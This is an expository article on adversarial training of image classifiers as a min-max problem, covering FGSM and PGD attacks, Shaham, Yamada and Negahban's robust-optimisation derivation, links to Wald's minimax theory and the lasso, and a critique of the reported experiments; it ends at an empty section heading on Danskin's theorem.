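# Adversarial training as min-max optimisation, and whether gradient descent on adversarial examples solves it

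## The min-max problem and what it would mean to solve it by gradient descent

Adversarial training teaches machine-learning models, above all neural networks that classify images, to keep the same answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to an input. During training, a program attacks the model by searching for slightly altered inputs on which it does badly, and the training procedure then adjusts the model on those inputs instead of the originals. Researchers usually state the aim as a min-max problem: find the model whose loss is smallest when an adversary may alter every input in the worst permitted way. The usual procedure does not necessarily solve that problem. This matters because a good enough solution would come with a guarantee against every permitted attack, including those that nobody has tried yet.

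### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input $x$, for instance an image written as a list of pixel values, and returns one of several labels. A neural network does this using a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. The network assigns a probability to every label and returns the most probable one. A loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network does on input $x$ when the correct label is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

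Gradient descent reduces the loss by repeatedly stepping against its gradient in $\theta$, which is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. If the gradient is nonzero, a small enough step against it lowers the loss. Any direction in which a small enough step lowers the loss is called a descent direction. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset at every step takes too long, so in practice one averages it over a small random batch of examples, called a mini-batch, takes a step, and draws the next batch.

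The same calculus works on the input. Hold $\theta$ fixed, take the gradient in $x$, and the slopes show which pixel changes raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy turned this into a one-step attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Every pixel moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other change of that size would raise it more. In the best-known example, reproduced in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a perturbation too faint to notice makes the classifier label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. A network can make such errors with high confidence. One network in the 2014 paper misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average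 confidence of 97.6%.

An adversarial example is an input altered in this way, within permitted limits, that keeps its original label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger way to find one than FGSM. It takes several smaller steps and pulls the input back inside the limits after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, compared the two attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their larger network, after ordinary training, labelled 95.2% of the test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 32.7% under FGSM and to 3.5% under twenty steps of PGD. Neither attack changed any pixel value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

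### The problem in symbols

To ask for protection one has to fix what the adversary may do. The perturbation set $S$ contains every change $\delta$ that the adversary may add to an input. Often it is the set of all changes that move no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The min-max problem, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, is then

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

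The term $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ is the loss on the altered input, with the label $y$ unchanged. The maximum over $\delta$ is the largest loss that any permitted change to this input can cause while the model stays fixed. Finding it is the inner maximisation, and a $\delta$ that attains it is a maximiser. One input may have several maximisers. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the maximum loss over $D$, the distribution from which inputs and labels come. This average is the population robust loss, a single number for each $\theta$. The outer minimisation is the search for the $\theta$ that makes this number small.

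Nobody has $D$. What one has is a sample of $n$ labelled examples, and the problem that a computer can work on replaces the expectation by an average over them:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{\delta_i \in S} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i).$$

This average is the training robust loss. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents it as a finite-sample approximation to the population quantity.

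The formula is attractive because bounding the maximum loss at an input bounds the loss for every permitted change to it. A cross-entropy loss below $\ln 2$, about 0.69, means that the correct label has more than half of the probability, so no other label can have a higher one. If the maximum loss at an input is below $\ln 2$, then no permitted attack on that input can succeed, whatever method the attacker uses to look for one.

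### The adversary moves second

The order of the two operations matters. The learner first commits to a $\theta$, and the adversary then picks the worst $\delta$ for each input separately, given that $\theta$.

For example, suppose there is one parameter $\theta$ and one input, the adversary can choose any $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the loss is $(\theta-\delta)^2$. An adversary who knows $\theta$ picks the end of the interval farther from it, so the robust loss is $(|\theta|+1)^2$. The learner minimises this by choosing $\theta = 0$, which gives a robust loss of 1. If the adversary has to choose $\delta$ first, the learner can set $\theta = \delta$ and reduce the loss to 0.

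The example also shows why minimising the worst-case loss is not the same as minimising the loss on a fixed set of adversarial examples. At $\theta = 0.5$, the worst perturbation is $\delta = -1$, with a loss of 2.25. If the learner saves that adversarial example and trains on it until its loss is zero, $\theta$ reaches $-1$. The worst perturbation is then $\delta = 1$, and the robust loss has risen to 4. If the learner instead recomputes the worst perturbation after each gradient step, with a step size of 0.1, the robust loss falls from 2.25 to 1.44 after one step and to about 1.08 after two.

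A real network can also withstand stale adversarial examples and still be vulnerable to new ones. Mądry and colleagues trained their larger CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples that were regenerated throughout training, and it then labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Seven-step PGD examples made against a copy with ordinary training reduced its accuracy only to 86.0%, while the same attack aimed at the network itself reduced it to 50.0%.

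### Shifted distributions, Wald and robust optimisation

The adversary can also be seen as choosing a new distribution. Moving every input by at most $\epsilon$ turns $D$ into a distribution within infinity-Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$ of it. This distance is the smallest $r$ for which one distribution can be rearranged into the other without moving any probability farther than $r$. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved that under mild conditions on the loss, the average of the worst losses at individual inputs equals the largest average loss over all distributions within distance $\epsilon$ of $D$, so long as the adversary leaves the labels alone. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) has a shorter version for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. It also shows that an adversary that only has to keep an average of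 the distances within $\epsilon$ is at least as strong, since it can move a few inputs much farther and leave the rest where they are.

Seen this way, the problem is close to one that the statistician Abraham Wald posed. In Wald's theory, someone must choose a rule for making decisions from data, knowing only that the true distribution belongs to some class. A minimax rule is one whose largest expected loss over the class is as small as possible. Wald sketched the theory in 1939, tied it to von Neumann's theory of games in 1945, and set it out in full in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). In the book, the experimenter plays against Nature, which picks the distribution. Wald conceded that one can hardly say Nature wants to do harm, but defended treating it as an opponent as a reasonable way to act in ignorance. In adversarial training, the class contains every distribution within $\epsilon$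 of $D$, and the opponent is an attacker who does want to do harm.

Wald also worked out when the order of play doesn't matter. He called a game strictly determined if its value is the same whichever player commits first, so that neither gains by learning the other's strategy. Letting players randomise their choices often makes a game strictly determined. If the adversary in the example above may toss a coin to choose between $-1$ and $1$, the learner's average loss is $\theta^2+1$, which is never below 1, and the learner no longer benefits from moving second. Pydi and Jog proved that an equilibrium of this kind exists for two-class classification when the loss counts errors and the classifier may be any region of Euclidean space. Their theorem does not cover neural networks with a fixed architecture, which cannot represent every such region, so for these networks we have to keep the order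 given in the formula.

The min-max problem also has roots in robust optimisation, a branch of operations research. Its practitioners assign no probabilities to an unknown quantity. They assume only that it lies in an uncertainty set, and choose the decision whose worst outcome over that set is best. *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2015) traces the approach to Soyster in 1973 and warns that a very large uncertainty set may make the decision too conservative to be useful. In adversarial training the perturbation set is the uncertainty set, so the same warning applies. Mądry and colleagues note that if pixel values run from 0 to 1, an adversary who may change each of them by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey. No classifier can withstand that, so training against such an adversary would be pointless.

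*Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010), a standard survey, treats the computational attractiveness of robust optimisation as central. It is doubtful whether this advantage carries over to neural networks. The loss has many valleys as a function of the parameters and many peaks as a function of the perturbation, and gradient steps are not generally guaranteed to find the deepest valley or the highest peak.

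### The claim and its five conditions

In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, a 2015 preprint published in a journal in 2018, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban argued that adversarial training is robust optimisation of a network. For each mini-batch, their procedure takes one ascent step on every input with the parameters fixed, then one descent step on the parameters using the altered inputs and their original labels. They acknowledged that finding the exact worst perturbation is intractable in general and that they used single steps as a substitute for full optimisation. Mądry and colleagues, who replaced the single ascent step with PGD, made a stronger claim and wrote that their experiments confirmed that "we can solve it reliably".

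These are claims of different strength. On a modest reading, the min-max problem explains what adversarial training is for and where its steps come from. On a strong reading, running the procedure produces a model whose robust loss is about as low as it can be. The modest reading could be true of a procedure that fails badly. For the strong one to hold, and for the result to be worth having, five conditions must be met:

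1. The attack finds the maximum, or comes close to it.
2. The gradient at the perturbation it finds lowers the robust loss.
3. Repeated steps bring the training robust loss to a low value.
4. A low value on the training data carries over to the distribution.
5. The loss stands in properly for errors.

The loss at any permitted perturbation an attack finds is at most the true maximum, so training on a weak attack reduces only a lower bound, which can fall to zero while the maximum stays the same. When Mądry and colleagues trained the larger CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, it correctly labelled 95.1% of test images altered by FGSM but 0.0% of those altered by seven-step PGD. They attribute this to the network overfitting to the very restricted set of examples that FGSM produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists other ways a model can look robust without being so, including masked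 gradients, where the input gradients no longer lead an attack to damaging changes that exist nearby.

Even if the attack is perfect, the gradient describes how the loss changes with $\theta$ when the perturbation is held fixed, while the worst perturbation changes with $\theta$. In the one-parameter example, a step of half the gradient from $\theta=0.5$ moves to $-1$ and raises the robust loss from 2.25 to 4. So the condition can hold at most for small steps. The usual argument that it does hold for small steps relies on Danskin's theorem, though Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their networks do not satisfy the theorem's exact assumptions.

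Even if every step reduces the adversarial loss, gradient descent may not reach a low value. It may stall, or the minimum itself may be high because the classes lie too close together. Pydi and Jog observe that zero error under attack is possible only if the classes are at least $2\epsilon$ apart. The minimum may also be high because the network is too small. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD ended up giving the same label to every input, although the same networks could classify accurately after ordinary training. They attributed this to the networks' limited capacity. However, a high final loss is weak evidence about its own cause, because it can occur either when no better parameters exist or when gradient descent fails to reach them.

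Going from sample to distribution poses a separate difficulty, because a hard limit on the adversary's reach can make the robust loss jump when the data change only slightly. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, give an example with three equally likely classes, each a single point in the plane, placed so that an adversary with $\epsilon = 1$ can just move all three to the origin. Even the best classifier can then only guess, and it is wrong two times in three. If one of the points is moved even slightly farther away, the adversary can no longer bring all three together, and the best achievable error drops to one in three.

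People ultimately care about mistakes, which cross-entropy does not count. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) writes the robust problem as a game over the classification error itself. This error jumps between 0 and 1 and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is useless for training, and a smooth surrogate loss has to take its place. The perturbation that maximises the surrogate may not cause an error, even when another permitted perturbation does. Suppose there are three labels and two permitted perturbations. Under the first, the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and each rival 0.30, so the loss is 0.92 and the answer is right. Under the second, the correct label gets 0.45 and one rival gets 0.50, so the loss is only 0.80 but the answer is wrong. An attack that maximises cross-entropy perfectly would return the first perturbation and miss the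 error. This cannot happen once the worst-case loss is below 0.69, because the correct label then always has a probability above one half. But twenty steps of PGD reduced the larger PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 45.8%, so its worst-case loss was at least 0.69 on more than half of the test images.

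## Shaham, Yamada and Negahban's derivation from robust optimisation

Shaham and colleagues start by minimising the training robust loss, but give each example its own uncertainty set, $U_i$, which contains every input the adversary may substitute for $x_i$. They then turn this objective into a runnable algorithm with two approximations, one for the maximum and one for the minimum.

### One step up, one step down

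Suppose the parameters are fixed for the moment. The exact inner problem is to find, for each example,

$$\delta_i^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta:\; x_i+\delta \in U_i} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i).$$

For a network this means searching a hilly surface with one dimension per pixel value: 784 for a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The search would also have to start again whenever $\theta$ changed. Shaham and colleagues therefore replace the loss by its first-order Taylor approximation, which is the flat surface that touches the loss at $x_i$:

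$$\hat{\delta}_i = \arg\max_{\delta:\; x_i+\delta \in U_i} \; L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \big\langle \nabla_x L(\theta, x_i, y_i),\, \delta \big\rangle.$$

The first term does not depend on $\delta$, so only the inner product matters. It multiplies each pixel's change by the slope of the loss with respect to that pixel and adds up the results. For the usual perturbation sets, a short formula gives the maximum and requires computing only one gradient.

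The outer problem gets the same treatment. Minimising fully over $\theta$ against the current perturbations would be slow, and, as the one-parameter example showed, can make the robust loss worse. So the procedure takes one descent step and then recomputes the perturbations. Their Algorithm 1 goes as follows:

1. Draw a mini-batch of training examples.
2. With $\theta$ fixed, compute the input gradient for each example and from it the perturbation $\hat{\delta}_i$.
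3. Replace each $x_i$ by $x_i+\hat{\delta}_i$ and keep the label $y_i$.
4. Take one gradient step on $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the altered batch.
5. Go on to the next mini-batch, and stop when the parameters settle.

An update needs two rounds of gradient computation where ordinary training needs one, so it costs roughly twice as much.

Step 4 treats the altered inputs as ordinary data, although they depend on the parameters. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already noticed this about their own method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent cannot account for how the adversary will react to a change in the parameters. They also tried smoother attacks, such as adding a scaled copy of the gradient, which let the learner take this reaction into account. These attacks had a much weaker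 regularising effect, which they thought might be because such examples are easier to resist.

### The ascent step for three norms

The formula for $\hat{\delta}$ depends on how one measures the size of a perturbation. The input gradient $g$ has one entry $g_j$ per pixel, and $\hat{\delta}$ maximises $g_1\delta_1 + \dots + g_d\delta_d$ over all perturbations $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$.

Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, size means the largest change to any single pixel. The pixels do not share a budget, so each one should move by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its slope:

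$$\hat{\delta} = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g), \qquad \text{predicted rise in loss: } \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 .$$

This is FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already derived from the same linearisation. Shaham and colleagues showed that it is one case of a general method.

Under the $\ell_2$ norm, size is ordinary Euclidean length. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the inner product of $g$ and $\delta$ is at most the product of their lengths, with equality when they point the same way. The best perturbation therefore follows the gradient itself:

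$$\hat{\delta} = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \text{predicted rise: } \epsilon\,\|g\|_2 .$$

The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes, so now the pixels do share a budget. A unit of it spent on pixel $j$ raises the linearised loss by $|g_j|$, and the adversary does best to spend everything on the steepest pixel, $k$:

$$\hat{\delta} = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_k)\, e_k, \qquad \text{predicted rise: } \epsilon\,\max_j |g_j| ,$$

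where $e_k$ is the vector with a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. With this step, Shaham and colleagues got a trained network to misread some MNIST digits after changing a single pixel.

### A linear example in which the step is exact

Take a classifier with two inputs, weights $w=(2,-1)$ and labels $+1$ and $-1$. Its margin on an example is $m = y\,(w\cdot x)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, the two-class form of cross-entropy. For $x=(1,1)$ and $y=+1$, the margin is $2-1=1$ and the loss is 0.313.

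The input gradient is about $(-0.538,\,0.269)$. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ the $\ell_\infty$ step lowers the first input by 0.25 and raises the second by 0.25. The altered input is $(0.75,\,1.25)$, its margin is $1.5-1.25=0.25$, and the loss is 0.576. The three norms compare like this:

| Perturbation set, $\epsilon=0.25$ | Worst perturbation | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(0,\,0)$ | 1 | 0.313 |
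| $\ell_1$ | $(-0.25,\,0)$ | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| $\ell_2$ | $(-0.224,\,0.112)$ | 0.441 | 0.497 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $(-0.25,\,0.25)$ | 0.25 | 0.576 |

The perturbation in each row raises the loss as much as any permitted perturbation can. The loss falls as the margin grows, and the margin is linear in the input, so the perturbation that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most. The linear approximation finds this perturbation, which is all that training needs from it, but it underestimates the resulting loss. For the $\ell_\infty$ step it predicts a loss of 0.515, which is too low because the logistic loss curves upwards.

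The round ends with a descent step of size 0.1. The gradient in $w$ at the altered input is about $(-0.328,\,-0.547)$, so the step moves the weights to $(2.033,\,-0.945)$. Recomputing the worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation for these weights gives a robust loss of 0.536, down from 0.576.

Linear classifiers can fail badly under this exact attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained one to tell threes from sevens in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% of their FGSM versions with $\epsilon=0.25$.

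### When the model is not linear

A network's input gradient describes the loss only near the original input, and the worst perturbation is usually farther away. Suppose the loss along a single pixel is $1+\delta-32\delta^3$, with $\delta$ between $-0.25$ and $0.25$. The slope at zero is 1, so the sign step goes to $+0.25$, where the loss is 0.75, below the unperturbed loss of 1. The worst perturbation is in the opposite direction, at $-0.25$, where the loss is 1.25.

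If the loss is smooth, one can bound how far the linear step falls short of the maximum loss. Suppose the input gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved, and every permitted perturbation has length at most $R$. By Taylor's theorem, the loss and its linear approximation then differ by at most $\beta R^2/2$ for every permitted perturbation. The approximation may overestimate the loss at the point it selects by this much and underestimate the loss at the true maximiser by the same amount, so the loss at the selected point is at most $\beta R^2$ below the maximum. The predicted gain shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$ and this bound in proportion to $\epsilon^2$, so the approximation is good for small enough perturbations, provided the gradient is not zero.

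The bound may be nearly uninformative at the perturbation sizes people use. For an $\ell_\infty$ set, $R^2$ is the number of pixels times $\epsilon^2$, which is 49 for MNIST at $\epsilon=0.25$. Many networks also have no finite $\beta$. The network in Shaham and colleagues' MNIST experiments uses rectified linear units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so its gradient can jump wherever a unit switches on or off.

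Their derivation contains no bound of this kind. It shows that FGSM examples maximise a linear approximation of the inner problem, and that the parameter update is one descent step on the loss at those examples. This is useful because it explains why one would train on such examples and what to change when the adversary has a different perturbation set. But it does not prove that the steps converge to a minimum of the robust loss or to anything else, or that the perturbations come close to the worst ones.

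The preprint's wording is less careful than its mathematics. The abstract says that adversarial training "is in fact robustification of the network optimization", and the conclusion describes a loss minimised "over worst-case examples". For a nonlinear network, however, the examples are worst-case only according to the linear approximation. The survey *Adversarial Examples* also confuses the approximation with the exact problem. It describes the perturbation as the result of a first-order Taylor expansion, but then gives the formula for the exact inner problem, with the full loss inside the maximum.

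Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues' *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) still described many of the available attacks and defences as heuristic, and used a distributional form of robust optimisation to get guarantees. In 2019, *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training* found little theoretical analysis of whether adversarial training converges or what robustness it can guarantee.

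### Two earlier methods as variants

Shaham and colleagues present their framework as a generalisation of earlier methods, and the nearest of these is the adversarial loss of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy:

$$\alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L\big(\theta,\; x+\epsilon\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big).$$

It mixes the loss on the original input with the loss on its FGSM version. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 in all their experiments, an initial guess that worked well enough that they kept it. In the linear example above, the mixed loss is halfway between 0.313 and 0.576, about 0.445.

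Shaham and colleagues call this loss a special case of their algorithm for a certain type of uncertainty. This is true with $\alpha=0$, but with $\alpha=0.5$ half of the objective is the loss on unaltered inputs. The mixed loss still fits the framework if we list every training example twice, once with an uncertainty set that contains only the original input and once with the full $\ell_\infty$ set. Half the sum of the two maxima is then the mixed loss, apart from the linear approximation. But a model that minimises the mixed loss need not minimise the robust loss, because it can give up some worst-case performance for better average performance on unaltered inputs.

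Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already written that their procedure can be seen as minimising the worst-case error under an adversary, or as learning to play a game against one. They spent only a few sentences on this and gave more attention to whether the procedure worked. They tested it on a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Adversarial training cut the network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%.

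They also tested whether training with random noise would work as well. Networks trained with random changes of $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ to each pixel still failed on 86.2% of FGSM examples, and those trained with uniform noise failed on 90.4%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so training on them seldom includes the perturbations that would make the model fail. In the linear example, the loss averaged over the four ways of moving each of two inputs up or down by 0.25 is 0.344, only slightly more than the 0.313 without noise, while the worst of the four gives 0.576.

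The other variant is the manifold tangent classifier, which Rifai and colleagues proposed in 2011. They assumed that natural inputs lie on a curved surface of much lower dimension than the space of all pixel arrays. Moving along this surface might tilt a digit slightly or thicken its strokes, but should not change its label, so training penalises the classifier when such movements change its output.

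In Shaham and colleagues' version, the adversary must stay on the surface and within a small distance $r$ of the original input. For small $r$ the surface is nearly flat, so the adversary can move only along combinations of its tangent directions. To first order, the best step is the input gradient projected onto those directions and scaled to length $r$. In the linear example, suppose the tangent direction is $(1,1)$ and $r=0.25$. The adversary must then change both inputs equally, and lowering each by 0.177 raises the loss to 0.364, compared with 0.497 for an $\ell_2$ adversary free to move in any direction.

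Training against this adversary discourages changes in the loss along the surface. The older method uses an explicit penalty to discourage changes in the network's output. Shaham and colleagues call the two methods analogous, which seems accurate.

### Worst cases and penalties

A regulariser is an extra term or procedure that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, often by penalising large weights. In linear regression, training with some well-known penalties is equivalent to minimising the worst-case loss when the data can change within set limits, and Shaham and colleagues build on this.

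Put the training inputs into a matrix $X$, one example per row, so that each column holds one feature across all the examples. Let $y$ now stand for the vector of target values, and measure the misfit by the length of the residual $y-Xw$. An adversary may add to every column a vector of length at most $c$. By the triangle inequality, the residual cannot grow by more than $c|w_1|+\dots+c|w_d|$. The adversary can achieve exactly that by pushing each column along the line of the residual, with whichever sign makes it longer. If $\Delta$ is the matrix of changes, then

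$$\max_{\Delta}\,\|y-(X+\Delta)w\|_2 \;=\; \|y-Xw\|_2 + c\,\|w\|_1 .$$

The right-hand side is a form of the lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to exactly zero. Shaham and colleagues cite *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2009), by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, for the connection. If the adversary's limit instead applies to the whole matrix, so that the squares of all the changes add up to at most $c^2$, the penalty becomes $c\,\|w\|_2$. This gives a form of ridge regression, which shrinks the weights but usually sets none to zero. The textbook versions of both methods square the misfit, and ridge also squares the penalty, so a given $c$ corresponds to a different penalty strength in those versions.

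The adversary in this result spreads a budget over a whole column or the whole matrix, while adversarial training gives every example its own budget. For a single regression example with absolute error, an $\ell_\infty$ adversary raises the error from $|y-w\cdot x|$ to $|y-w\cdot x|+\epsilon\|w\|_1$, and an $\ell_2$ adversary raises it to $|y-w\cdot x|+\epsilon\|w\|_2$. The same norms appear, but they are added to each example's error, so squaring the errors no longer gives the ordinary lasso or ridge.

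Classification brings a further difference. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy worked out the robust loss of logistic regression under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. For an intercept $b$ it is

$$\ln\!\Big(1+\exp\big(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,(w\cdot x+b)\big)\Big).$$

(The paper prints it with $y$ in front of the whole bracket, which is correct only for $y=+1$.) The term $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ looks like the lasso penalty, but it sits inside the loss and reduces the margin, so it adds almost nothing to the loss once the margin is large. If the weights in the example were $(20,-10)$, the margin of 10 would fall to 2.5 and the robust loss would be only 0.079, whereas adding $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ to the loss as an ordinary penalty would add 7.5. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy remark that the penalty therefore overstates the harm the adversary can do. On MNIST, they found that maxout networks trained well on adversarial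 examples with $\epsilon=0.25$, but an $\ell_1$ penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the training error stuck above 5%.

For a network, the input gradient plays the role of $w$. To first order, the worst loss under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations is $L+\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, so adversarial training roughly penalises steep input gradients. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015), which came out in the same month as Shaham and colleagues' preprint, develops this idea for a range of norms. On MNIST, with the pixels treated as an unordered list, a maxout network's test error fell from 0.94% to 0.84% with the $\ell_\infty$ version and to 0.78% with the $\ell_2$ version. The paper concludes that the $\ell_2$ version consistently beats FGSM, but the gap between 0.84% and 0.78% is six digits in a test set of 10,000, and these are errors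 on unaltered images, which do not measure robustness.

The resemblance has limits. *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* (2020) contrasts the hard requirement of classifying adversarial examples correctly with the soft penalties that other methods add to the loss. A penalty on the gradient at $x$ only constrains the loss near $x$. An adversarial example is at least an actual point at the edge of the perturbation set, and the network must classify it correctly even where the linear approximation fails.

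### The experiments

Shaham and colleagues tested the algorithm on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST they trained an ordinary network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, which classified 99.09% of the test digits correctly. They attacked it with the one-step methods for all three norms and stored 1,203 adversarial examples that it misclassified, all made from digits it had classified correctly. Then they retrained the network with Algorithm 1, once for each norm.

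| MNIST network | Original test digits | Stored adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.09% | 0% |
| Algorithm 1, $\ell_1$ | 99.16% | 33.83% |
| Algorithm 1, $\ell_2$ | 99.28% | 76.55% |
| Algorithm 1, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.33% | 79.96% |

The zero in the first row is by construction, since the collection contains only examples that fooled that network. The other figures in the last column measure something weaker than robust accuracy, because the attacker aimed the stored examples at a different network and never saw the retrained ones. The collection also mixes perturbations from three norms, so the figures do not give accuracy over any one perturbation set.

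For CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was a variant of VGG, a standard deep image classifier, with 90.79% accuracy on the test images. The results after retraining differ between versions of the preprint. In one, a network retrained with $\ell_2$ perturbations scored 91.04% on the test images and 59.72% on 1,547 stored examples. In another, the retrained network scored 91.36% on the test images and 65.01% on 1,712 stored examples. The ordinary network got none of the stored examples right in either version. Retraining with the algorithm took about as many passes through the data as ordinary training.

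Shaham and colleagues also made new adversarial examples against each retrained network, using its own parameters. This is a better test because the adversary chooses its perturbations after the parameters are fixed, as in the min-max problem. On both datasets, the retrained networks were more robust than the ordinary ones over a range of $\epsilon$. But FGSM was the only attack, and it takes the same kind of single linearised step that the networks had trained against. If training had made the linear approximation worse near the data without making the network harder to fool, this test would have shown the same improvement.

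Mądry and colleagues raised the objection in 2017 and supported it with a result from the experiments. Shaham and colleagues report about 70% accuracy at $\epsilon=0.7$. When $\epsilon$ is above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so the classifier must give them all the same label. The most common digit makes up about 11% of the MNIST test set, so true robust accuracy at $\epsilon=0.7$ cannot be higher than that. At least 59 of the 70 percentage points come from the weakness of the attack.

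FGSM misses the grey square because it moves a pixel by the full 0.7 wherever the gradient is not zero. MNIST pixels are nearly all 0 or 1, so if the results are clipped to $[0, 1]$, these pixels end up at 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1, and never at 0.5. The most damaging image is well inside the perturbation set, but FGSM only tries a corner. The networks may still have gained something at smaller $\epsilon$, but the FGSM curves don't show how much. Later work with multi-step attacks showed that one-step training can fail badly.

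Shaham and colleagues also stress that their training improved accuracy on unaltered images. The improvements are small. Out of 10,000 test images, the network classified 24 more digits correctly in the best MNIST case and 57 more photographs in the better CIFAR-10 case, and the tables don't show how much the results varied across repeated training runs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had found a similar improvement on MNIST, where errors fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. Stronger adversaries seem to reverse the effect. Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network lost about eight percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images when they trained it against PGD, and *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* disputes the natural expectation that robust training can only help ordinary performance. The gains in the 2015 experiments may therefore have depended on using a mild adversary.

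### The journal version and a concurrent paper

The paper appeared in the journal *Neurocomputing* in 2018. The preprint's title referred to increasing the local stability of "neural nets", which the journal version changed to "supervised models". The derivation justifies the broader title because it uses nothing specific to networks. It applies to any model whose loss has gradients in the input and in the parameters, and for a linear classifier, as in the example above, the inner step is exact. However, the wider scope does not improve convergence or reduce the error of the linear step in the nonlinear models that most people want to protect.

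Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, set up the same min-max problem as Shaham and colleagues, with a norm ball around each training input. They submitted a first version, *Learning With Adversary*, on 10 November, a week before Shaham and colleagues' preprint. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) credits Huang and colleagues with defining the problem first, and Shaham and colleagues with the view from robust optimisation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the logistic-regression objective of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy is the linear case of theirs, but found that the earlier work lacked any analysis showing that the resulting classifiers are robust.

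One of their two attacks linearises the probability of the correct label and pushes it down. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations this is FGSM again. Their other attack goes through the wrong labels one at a time. Let $p_y$ and $p_j$ be the probabilities of the correct label and of a rival $j$, and let $h_y$ and $h_j$ be their gradients in the input. According to the linear approximation, the shortest perturbation that brings the rival level has length

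$$\frac{p_y-p_j}{\|h_j-h_y\|_*},$$

where the star marks the norm that gives the predicted rise in the formulas above: $\ell_1$ for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, $\ell_2$ for $\ell_2$, and $\ell_\infty$ for $\ell_1$. The attack picks the rival with the smallest value. Suppose that the correct label has probability 0.6, one rival has 0.3 and another 0.1. If the norms in the denominator are 1 for the first rival and 5 for the second, the distances are 0.3 and 0.1, so the less likely rival is the easier one to reach. An attack that looks only at the correct label's probability has no way of noticing this. In their own tests, Huang and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy more than FGSM did for perturbations of the same size.

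Shaham, Yamada and Negahban also proposed a version of the training that perturbs the output of a network's lower layers instead of the raw input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had had trouble with this approach because networks with unbounded hidden units made the hidden values so large that a perturbation of fixed size hardly mattered.

Huang and colleagues also gave a reason for the descent step. They argue that, under a continuity condition, the derivative of the maximum loss with respect to the parameters equals, almost everywhere, the derivative of the ordinary loss at the worst perturbation, with that perturbation held fixed. This would justify treating altered inputs as ordinary data, but it requires an exact maximiser, and their algorithm, like that of Shaham and colleagues, uses an approximate one.

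## Danskin's theorem and the gradient at a worst-case example

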